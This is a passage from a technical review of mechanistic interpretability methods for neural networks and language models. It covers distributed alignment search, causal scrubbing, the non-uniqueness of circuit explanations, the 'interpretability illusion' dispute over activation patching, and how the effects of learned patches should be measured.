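Variables can share the same neurons. Suppose two neurons have the values 1 and 3 on the base and 5 and 5 on the source, and later layers read their sum as one variable and their difference as another. Copying the first neuron from the source gives 5 and 3, which changes the difference from −2 to 2 and makes the sum 8 instead of the source's 10. To swap the sum alone, the experimenter has to set the neurons to 4 and 6, which add up to 10 and keep the base's difference of −2.

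Distributed alignment search, another proposal from Geiger and colleagues, finds such combinations by training. An invertible map $\phi$, originally a rotation, converts the activation into new coordinates, and the researcher reserves a fixed number of them for the variable. The patched activation is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(m \odot \phi(h_s) + (1-m) \odot \phi(h_b)\big)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, $m$ is 1 for the reserved coordinates and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The network's own weights stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ until the patched network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts, and the researcher then measures IIA on pairs that the training did not use.

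A failed search is weak evidence against the algorithm, because it shows only that training found no suitable set of that many directions at that layer. The variable may be somewhere else or in a form that $\phi$ cannot express. A successful search shows that swapping certain directions makes the network behave like the algorithm, but this can happen even with directions that the network doesn't normally use.

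Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether a hypothesis leaves out anything the network uses. If eight neurons carry only $L$, their activations from any input with the same $L$ should work equally well. The experimenter therefore replaces them with activations from a random input that has the same $L$, does the same for every other part according to its supposed role, and replaces the parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from any input. If the network's performance drops, it was using some detail missing from the hypothesis, such as which item came first. Interchange interventions instead check that an answer changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing cannot detect needless detail, because a hypothesis in which every feature of the input matters permits no replacements and always passes.

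### Thousands of explanations for one small network

All of these tests can reject an algorithm, but more than one algorithm may get a perfect score. In statistics, a model is identifiable if data could determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux and colleagues extend the term to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same criteria. They count two explanations as incompatible if the explanations propose different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

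They trained a tiny network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every candidate. They worked in both directions that researchers use in practice, starting once from circuits and once from algorithms.

One study ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. It then tried to label each neuron in those circuits with a logic gate, which means choosing a cut-off that turns the neuron's activation into 0 or 1. A set of labels is valid only if each gate follows from the gates feeding into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels each, or 45,543 in total.

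They started with two different formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, keeping only mappings with an IIA of 1. After they discarded redundant mappings, 159 remained. Both formulas had perfect mappings, so the test did not identify a single algorithm or a single location for it.

One circuit in a second network of the same size has 24 valid sets of labels. The activation of one of its neurons is at one extreme when both inputs are 1, at the other when both are 0, and in between when they differ. The neuron computes "not both" with a cut-off of −0.003 and "neither" with a cut-off of 0.321. Twelve of the 24 explanations label this neuron "not both" and a neighbour "neither", and the other twelve swap the two labels. No experiment on the circuit's outputs could favour one cut-off over the other.

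But the counts overstate the disagreement. The first two formulas that Méloux and colleagues list for this circuit are the same once we remove a step from the second that changes nothing. When they tried all 56 XOR formulas of limited depth on this network, four had perfect mappings. Two of these were "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". By De Morgan's law, these describe the same computation with 0 and 1 exchanged inside, so it makes sense to count them once. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes this idea in its definitions by grouping all the alignments that lead to the same interpretation into one class. But grouping doesn't remove the conflict over which neuron computes "neither", and two different neurons in the same network could each carry "A or B".

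XOR is also easy to match, because it has only four distinct inputs and so only sixteen base and source pairs for each variable. But Méloux and colleagues found that the problem grew in larger networks, even though a false explanation could fail in more ways there. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds, since the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

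Making the training harder helped only a little. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, but the decline was not significant beyond four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of labelled circuits from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined only its last few layers, which had ten neurons in total. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

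Most of these searches used one criterion at a time. The completeness test from the previous section would reject any circuit that leaves out a working duplicate of itself, so it would probably eliminate some of the 85. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many incompatible circuits remain after selecting for both faithfulness and minimality. In one of its examples, exchanging certain parts of the model leaves it unchanged, so the two smallest explanations are mirror images and we can't choose between them by simplicity.

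### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter and colleagues prove a broader result under five assumptions. If the map $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs the task, with an IIA of 1.

| Assumption | Support for it |
|---|---|
| One could list all possible inputs in a sequence | True of text and of digital images |
| Different inputs give different activations at every layer | Proved for transformers with random initial weights (with probability 1); no collisions among 1,280,000 inputs to the small equality network |
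| At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it | Can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly all outputs |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network gets the task right | Otherwise it would disagree with the algorithm even without any swaps |

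The proof constructs $\phi$ one layer at a time. Real inputs produce activations that are separate points in a continuous space, so $\phi$ can move each of them wherever we like. Sutter and colleagues choose a $\phi$ under which each coordinate has a different value for every input. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm.

Suppose we swap the coordinate reserved for $L$. The mixture has the source's serial number in one place and the base's in all the others. No real input produces such a mixture, so we can choose which activation $\phi^{-1}$ maps it to. The two serial numbers identify both inputs, so we can work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap. We then make $\phi^{-1}$ map the mixture to an activation from which the remaining layers give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation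 exists. Because the network is continuous, small changes to that activation don't alter the answer, so there are infinitely many to choose from and we never have to use the same one twice. The network therefore agrees with the algorithm on every swap.

In this construction, the map looks up the two inputs, computes the algorithm's answer and gives the network an activation that produces it. The score would be perfect even if the network solved the task in a completely different way.

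Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training could find such a map or that the map would work on new inputs. In one experiment, they tested an implausible algorithm for the equality task that copies the first item and then does everything else in one step. A flexible learned map reached an IIA of only about 50% on new data, and no more than 55% even on its 1,280,000 training examples. When they trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, so it could memorise a small training set but not a large one.

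With more natural algorithms, flexible maps also did well on new data. For the equality network, a rotation matched the algorithm with variables $L$ and $R$ in the early layers but did much worse in the third. That pattern would normally suggest where the network computes the two comparisons. When Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a ten-layer invertible network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps exceeded 80% IIA even on a network with random weights.

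They then turned to the indirect object task and four models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the giver, Kristi, is named second, so the answer is "Juana". If we replace the variable's value with the one from a sentence where the giver is named first, the algorithm's answer becomes "Kristi".

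Only the two larger models learn this task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm with all four, and the alignment was perfect for versions of all four with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model begins to solve the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. The theorem doesn't cover these results, since it assumes a network that gets the task right. They suggest that in practice the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers, because a map can supply an ability that the model lacks.

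The original training and test data had no sentences in common but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that the map had never encountered, they could no longer find an alignment for the random model, even with a flexible map. The flexible map still aligned perfectly with the trained model. The map for the random model had probably learned facts about particular names, while the trained model had a variable that worked for any name. Testing on new names therefore helps only if the researcher knows which kind of novelty matters.

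### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations of the original method, which can't store a table of serial numbers. Most published work already has this restriction, usually justified by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. If the hypothesis is true of a variable, a rotation is flexible enough to find that variable.

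Linear maps identified the right algorithm in one experiment by Sutter and colleagues. The task had three pairs of items, and the answer was true if the middle pair matched and at least one of the other pairs did too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then returns true if either check succeeds. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether the first or last pair does, then returns true if both checks succeed. They trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer, and linear maps there scored 100% for that algorithm and about 75% for the other. On a network trained on the second algorithm, they scored 100% for the second and about 65% for the first. With flexible maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% on both networks. But the training had put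 the variables in specific neurons, so a simple map was bound to work. The experiment shows that linear maps can distinguish algorithms when the encoding is simple, but not whether ordinary training produces simple encodings.

There is evidence that networks don't always encode variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A rotation can still isolate the circle, because it lies in a plane. But other studies they cite found encodings of sentence structure that linear methods capture less well, so a search limited to rotations could miss a variable that the network uses.

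The same problem arose earlier with probes. A powerful probe might learn the property on its own instead of finding it in the network's representations, while a weak one might miss it. Several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity were proposed, but according to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled the question.

As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the flexible map scored highly throughout. This is a reason to trust the linear map more. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but admit they cannot formalize it. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that it too had learned some of the task.

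*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable that a researcher has proposed. In one test, a map more flexible than a rotation let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more expressive maps when simple ones fail, because a variable can exist in a form that simple maps cannot capture.

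The assumption of linearity therefore needs evidence other than the alignment score. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) measures whether a given representation permits a linear description instead of assuming that it does. The paper studies transformations of images and proves that a natural class of simple maps, which treat each dimension separately, cannot represent a transformation that eventually returns to its starting point, as a full rotation does. Measuring the variable in question this way would justify a linear map much better than a high IIA does. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to believe the variable is linear, and otherwise examining how accuracy grows with the complexity of the map.

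### Neuron groups in pretrained language models

The networks in the XOR experiments were tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks a narrower version of their question about pretrained models, starting from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 related neurons, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. The demonstration shows that the related neurons affect the answer, but not whether removing some other group would have the same effect.

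Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The main questions have two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for example, the model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons, copied in their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), and measured whether the model then favored the intermediate answer, Simba, over the final one.

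| | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the 12 neurons switched the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions where 12 random neurons did | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that switched the Lion King answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Switched questions where two non-overlapping subsets each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

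A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 switched questions, either of two subsets with no neuron in common could do it. Calling either one the place where the model represents Simba would ignore the other. Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They occurred in 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by fewer than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that threshold after seeing some of the data and calls the finding exploratory.

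Any threshold would produce part of this pattern. If the model prefers "Scar" by only 1 logit, many different small changes would each be enough to reverse that preference, and two unrelated groups of neurons may each supply one. Two such groups are weaker evidence of duplicate mechanisms than two complete circuits would be. Yavuz also searched only within 12 chosen neurons, so there may be more alternatives outside them. Nor did Yavuz confirm the non-overlapping subsets by having the model write out its answers. But Yavuz cites recent work by Chen and colleagues that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, all of them sparse and faithful.

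Yavuz's results also don't show that the models follow the two-step algorithm. In a proper interchange intervention, we would copy in the intermediate answer from another question and predict the new final answer. For example, if we copied "Kenya" into the question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the model should answer "Nairobi". Yavuz copied activations from other two-step questions, but only measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. It fell by about 85% to 92%, so a good part of the effect comes from disrupting the answer and does not require the matching intermediate fact.

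A simpler experiment shows how misleading a group of neurons can be. Yavuz set 12 selected neurons in a smaller Qwen3 model to zero on questions about capital cities, which lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing the same neurons had a similar effect on new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost none. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from a question about a different capital changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended on the neurons being active, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

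All of these experiments sample inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove limits on how far an explanation can depart from a language model over a whole region of inputs. They study replacement networks, which stand in for part of a model and have more readable features. Sparse autoencoders are one kind, and transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer, are another. They call a replacement $\delta$-equivalent to the part it stands for if, at every point in a region of possible activations $\mathcal{H}$, no entry of its output is off by more than $\delta$. For an MLP layer and its transcoder $\mathrm{TC}$ the condition is

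$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(H) - \mathrm{TC}(H)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for all } H \in \mathcal{H}$$

The region covers the activations from altered versions of a sentence, such as those with synonyms, and all the points between them. Verification software proves an upper bound on the smallest possible $\delta$, and a search for bad cases gives a lower bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the rise cannot be explained only by the software being too cautious. Retraining a sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with verification in mind lowered the proven upper bound by about 90%.

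Such a proof covers cases that no sample would include, but it doesn't make the explanation unique. The retrained autoencoder used about 14 active features on average, 81% fewer than the original, and stayed closer to the model by this measure. The two autoencoders describe the same activations with quite different numbers of features. A small $\delta$ limits the error in a replacement network's output but doesn't determine which features the network uses.

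### Whether one explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view that an explanation is good if it lets people predict or control the model. Several explanations can then be good at once, so it need not matter that many algorithms match. They recall a dispute over distributed alignment search, in which critics objected that the method can activate pathways the model does not normally use. Its defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still predict the model's behaviour and allow people to change it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

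Explanations can also differ without conflicting. A network that computes both $L$ and $R$ in the equality task also satisfies a coarser algorithm that computes $L$ and does everything else in one step. Both descriptions are true, at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and the level of detail in their experiments so that their counts would not consist of such pairs.

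However, people who say that a network implements an algorithm usually mean that it actually runs that algorithm, not just that the description is useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this view realist and argues that it depends on identifiability, because evidence that fits several algorithms equally well cannot show which one the network runs. Méloux and colleagues add that people tend to feel they understand something only when they have a single coherent account of it, and that incompatible accounts leave the matter unresolved.

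The comparison with mechanics is limited because physicists have proved that the two versions agree in every case they cover, while two algorithms with perfect scores on a network are known to agree only on the swaps that someone tried. In the indirect object task, for example, discarding the repeated name and discarding the name before "gave" lead to different answers only on non-standard prompts. Either rule predicts the model's answers on standard prompts, but anyone who wants to know what the model will do elsewhere has to find out which is right. So even on the pragmatic view, an explanation has to be close to unique when people rely on it beyond the cases used to test it.

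Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and checking it against several kinds of evidence instead of a single score. They doubt that this will always produce one answer, since finding circuits is computationally hard in general and the evidence may never be enough. How much that matters depends on what the explanation is for. One working set of neurons is enough to steer a model away from an unwanted answer. But showing that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users requires ruling out every explanation that includes one, and a perfect score for a harmless algorithm doesn't rule out any of them.

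## Interventions that change the output for the wrong reason

The critics of distributed alignment search mentioned in the previous section objected that a patch can change a model's answer by a route the model never uses on ordinary inputs. A successful patch may therefore not show where the model stores a variable.

### A patch in a three-unit network

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem on a small network. The network multiplies its input $x$ by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, then sums those units with the weights (0, 2, 1) to get the output. For input 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The output always equals the input, and only the third unit contributes to it. The first unit also holds a copy of the input, but its output weight is 0. The second unit has an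 output weight of 2, but its value is always 0.

Suppose we patch from a run on input 5, where the hidden state is (5, 0, 5). Copying the first unit gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Copying the second unit changes nothing, since it is 0 in both runs. Copying the third gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected, since that unit carries the signal.

We can also patch along the sum of the first two directions, which after scaling to length one is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. With $h_b$ the hidden state on input 1 and $h_s$ the hidden state on input 5, the patched state is

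$$h' = h_b + \big(v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b\big)\,v$$

The bracket equals $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), with the third unit still at its old value of 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. We would see the same output if $v$ carried the input to the output, although neither of the units it combines does. The first unit differs between the two runs, and because the patch moves both units together, that difference also changes the second unit, which affects the output.

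Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if changing the activation's component along it never changes the output, as with the first unit. They call a direction dormant if patching it with values from real inputs barely changes the output, but some other value would change it substantially, as with the second unit. A misleading direction combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

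Real networks have plenty of room for such combinations in their MLP layers. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix $W_{out}$ compresses their values to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on what the layer writes, but the activations can still vary along them from one input to another. If $v$ is an equal mix of a disconnected direction $v_c$ and a dormant direction $v_d$, then patching along it changes the layer's output by

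$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, v_c^\top (a_s - a_b)\; W_{out}\, v_d$$

where $a_s$ and $a_b$ are the activations on the source and the base. The disconnected direction determines the size of the change, and the dormant one determines its effect. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP layer that sits between two components passing a feature along the residual stream, whatever the layer itself computes.

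### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect object task. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send name movers in later layers information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the single direction in that MLP that best carried the name's position, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched along each direction between prompts with the two names in opposite orders, to try to make the model prefer the wrong name. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not used in the search.

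Their main measure is the percentage by which the patch cuts the logit difference. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above that the wrong name has the higher one. They also count how often the model gives the wrong name.

| Patch | Cut in logit difference | Wrong name given |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% |
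| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part alone | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction inside it cut the logit difference by almost half. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that $W_{out}$ ignores. That part has no effect by itself, so the result matches the toy network.

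The residual-stream direction passes the same checks. Some later component can read every part of the residual stream, so the researchers counted a part as connected if the three name movers read it. Removing the unconnected part of the direction barely weakened the patch. The learned direction was also close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions. They consider the residual stream safer to patch because everything that reaches a later layer at that position passes through it, so no earlier signal can bypass the patch. When an MLP is patched, the original signal remains in the residual stream and competes with the patched one.

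They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones of similar scale, repeated the search, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The direction they found cut the logit difference even more than the original one. A direction can therefore have this effect even if the MLP has learned nothing about names.

The same numbers could also arise if the MLP contains two sets of directions that carry the name's position and cancel each other out. Patching one set would then reveal a mechanism that patching the whole layer hides. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they think it unlikely because directions like this should exist in nearly every intermediate MLP, and it would be odd if all of those layers contained strong signals that almost exactly cancelled.

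### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition also covers good explanations. They take the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and split its direction (0, 0, 1) into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas patching the third unit itself moves it to 5, so the test that classified the MLP direction as an illusion classifies the third unit as one too.

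This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again. But the test can't separate the good direction from the bad one in the toy network either way. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the third unit's 1.8. With rescaling, both give 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction and every remainder points along it. The test can be more informative in GPT-2 small, where $W_{out}$ reads 768 dimensions.

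Makelov and colleagues had already conceded a related point in their original paper. If we rotate the toy network's hidden space so that $v$ becomes one of the axes, the other two can be $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$ and $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$. The hidden state for input $x$ then has coordinates $x/\sqrt{2}$, $-3x/\sqrt{6}$ and 0, and the output weights are $\sqrt{2}$, 0 and $\sqrt{3}$. The output depends on $x$ only through the first axis, because the second has zero output weight and the third is always 0. In this basis $v$ looks like the real direction, and the original third unit is a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either basis.

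They reply that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream. They regard the boundaries between components as meaningful because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, and they therefore count the MLP direction as illusory. Treating these boundaries as meaningful is reasonable for transformers, but the case for calling the direction an illusion depends on that assumption.

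Wu and colleagues add that there is no reason for a true representation to exclude the dimensions that the next layer ignores, because activations vary with the input in many directions, including those. They agree that directions like the one in the MLP are common, but consider them facts about the geometry of activations that interpretability methods should be able to find.

They also dispute the experiments. The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. They distrust the percentage cut in the logit difference because it can be large when the output has barely changed. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the cut is about 50%. But GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged about 3.3 on these prompts, so a 46.7% cut lowers the typical odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about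 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since four heads write the position signal and three others are its main readers.

The objection about training is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also searched for directions that change a fact, for example by making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to reproduce one answer, so it matches a trivial algorithm that returns whatever the source prompt would have returned. The direction would probably not work for any other fact. The objection doesn't apply to the indirect object experiment, which tested on new names and a new template.

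Wu and colleagues repeated the name-position search and got an interchange intervention accuracy of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about position, so neither side believes that GPT-2 small normally uses this MLP direction. The two sides disagree about whether the test that rejects the direction is sound, and whether the direction reveals something about the model or only about the method.

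### States that no input produces

In the toy network, the first and third units are always equal and the second is always 0, so no input can produce the state (3, 2, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patched activations often lie outside the range that the model normally produces. Suppose a model's activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. The paper reports measurable shifts of this kind with distributed alignment search, sparse autoencoders and patches along the mean difference between two classes.

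An unnatural state isn't necessarily a problem. Patching the toy network's third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, but the output ignores the first unit, so the computation proceeds as it would for input 5. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless, and pernicious if they activate pathways that are normally inactive. Whether an unnatural state is a problem also depends on the claim. The state (3, 2, 1) is bad evidence about how the network copies its input but good evidence that we can control its output by moving along $v$.

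To measure how often searches find patches that work for the wrong reason, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into four pretrained models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways do nothing on any benchmark prompt but respond when a patch pushes the activations outside their usual range. Switching them off shows whether a successful patch depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", for three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successes of distributed alignment search got most of their margin from the hidden pathway. On subject–verb agreement, the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. The search seems to use whichever pathway is easier, and its score doesn't show which one it used.

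Checking whether the patched activation looks natural didn't help identify successes that used the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, successes that depended on a planted pathway were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream, which forces later neurons to stay within the ranges seen in normal runs with the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. When the pathway drove individual neurons out of range, a random wrong-mechanism success scored higher on this test than a random genuine one 82% to 100% of the time. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, this happened 39% to 70% of the time on the three larger models.

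In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of standard patches' successes relied on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the direction it would normally find and from one or more of the directions along which activations vary most, few patches still succeeded, and about 30% of those successes relied on out-of-range neurons. But the same measure had caught no more than 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of activations was abnormal, so similar cases in the unmodified models would have gone unnoticed. The low rates also don't show that patches inside MLPs are safe, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer problems.

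### When a part does more than the whole

Whole-state patching copies the entire activation at a location and needs no training, so it offers a reference for learned patches. Learned patches often score higher, even though they change only part of the activation. On CausalGym, a benchmark for locating linguistic features in models, distributed alignment search patches along a learned direction and typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Researchers have usually taken higher scores to mean that a method isolates the feature more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, argue that most of the excess comes from how the direction was trained.

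Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To a first approximation, patching along a direction $d$ of length one changes the output by

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

Patching the whole state changes the output by $w^\top \Delta$. If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to that total. So patching one direction can change the output more than patching the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

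In an example with two coordinates, changing the input changes only the first coordinate, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output is the sum of both, so $w = (1, 1)$. Whole-state patching raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ moves the state by about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves the state by (0.15, −0.35) and lowers the output by 0.21. The extra 0.21 from the halfway direction comes from moving the second coordinate, which stays fixed when the input changes. The variable lies entirely along the first coordinate, so the larger effect doesn't show that the halfway direction describes it better.

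The excess grows with the angle $\theta$ between $\Delta$ and $w$. The best single direction has

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of the whole state. This ratio is 1.21 at 45 degrees. In the toy network the angle is about 72 degrees and the ratio 2.08, so a search for the largest effect would raise the output not to 5 but to about 9.3. At 90 degrees the whole state has no effect, but the best direction still does, which is the pattern Makelov and colleagues found. Measured just before the output on tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which would give a ratio of about 3.3.

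Distributed alignment search is usually trained with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer and so favours directions with a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it this way on 90 tasks and 14 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They patched the final position after the last layer. All of the input's influence on the answer passes through this state, so patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. The learned direction had a larger effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and its median effect was between 1.64 and 3 times as large, depending on the model. They then changed only the objective, to a squared error that penalises any departure from the effect of replacing the input. From the same starting directions, the typical result was within 3% of that effect.

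Earlier in the network, patching the whole state at one position usually produces only part of the effect of replacing the whole input. In six small models, directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Training with squared error didn't fix this when the target was the effect of replacing the whole input, but it removed most of the excess when the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same location.

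A search optimized for a certain effect can be expected to get close to it, and doing so doesn't make the resulting direction correct. But the experiment shows that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the target the researcher chose. The difference between the average activations of two classes avoids this circularity because it involves no training on the output, and it also gave effects close to those of whole-state patching on most tasks.

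### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting the effect of a learned patch. The researcher first measures a reference effect by patching the whole state at the same place. Because some places matter only together with others, the researcher patches the place both alone and in addition to a patch of one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and uses the larger effect. The researcher then reports the learned effect as a multiple of the reference and attributes any reliable excess to the training objective. If the reference shows no positive effect but the learned patch does, the researcher should not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

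They also advise repeating the learned patch with all later attention weights frozen at their original values, because a patch can work by making later positions attend more to the patched one. The results below are for Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the first three rows the model completes "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the last row uses a different sentence. Each effect is given as a multiple of the effect of replacing the whole input.

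| Place patched | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Learned effect, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Final position, after the last layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very" in the other sentence, layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

At "sweet" the learned patch has about the same effect as the network's own computation, but at "cherished" it has 8.5 times as much, nearly all of it through attention. In the last row, the learned effect is not evidence of whether the network uses the place. That effect is unusually large; the typical learned effect at such places was only 0.04.

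Whole-state patching of the MLP doesn't push GPT-2 small towards the wrong name, so the 46.7% cut from patching the disputed direction is an effect the layer doesn't normally produce on these prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether to call this an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues would, evidence of structure hidden in the model. Whole-state patching measures only a layer's net effect, so it can't rule out signals that cancel inside it.

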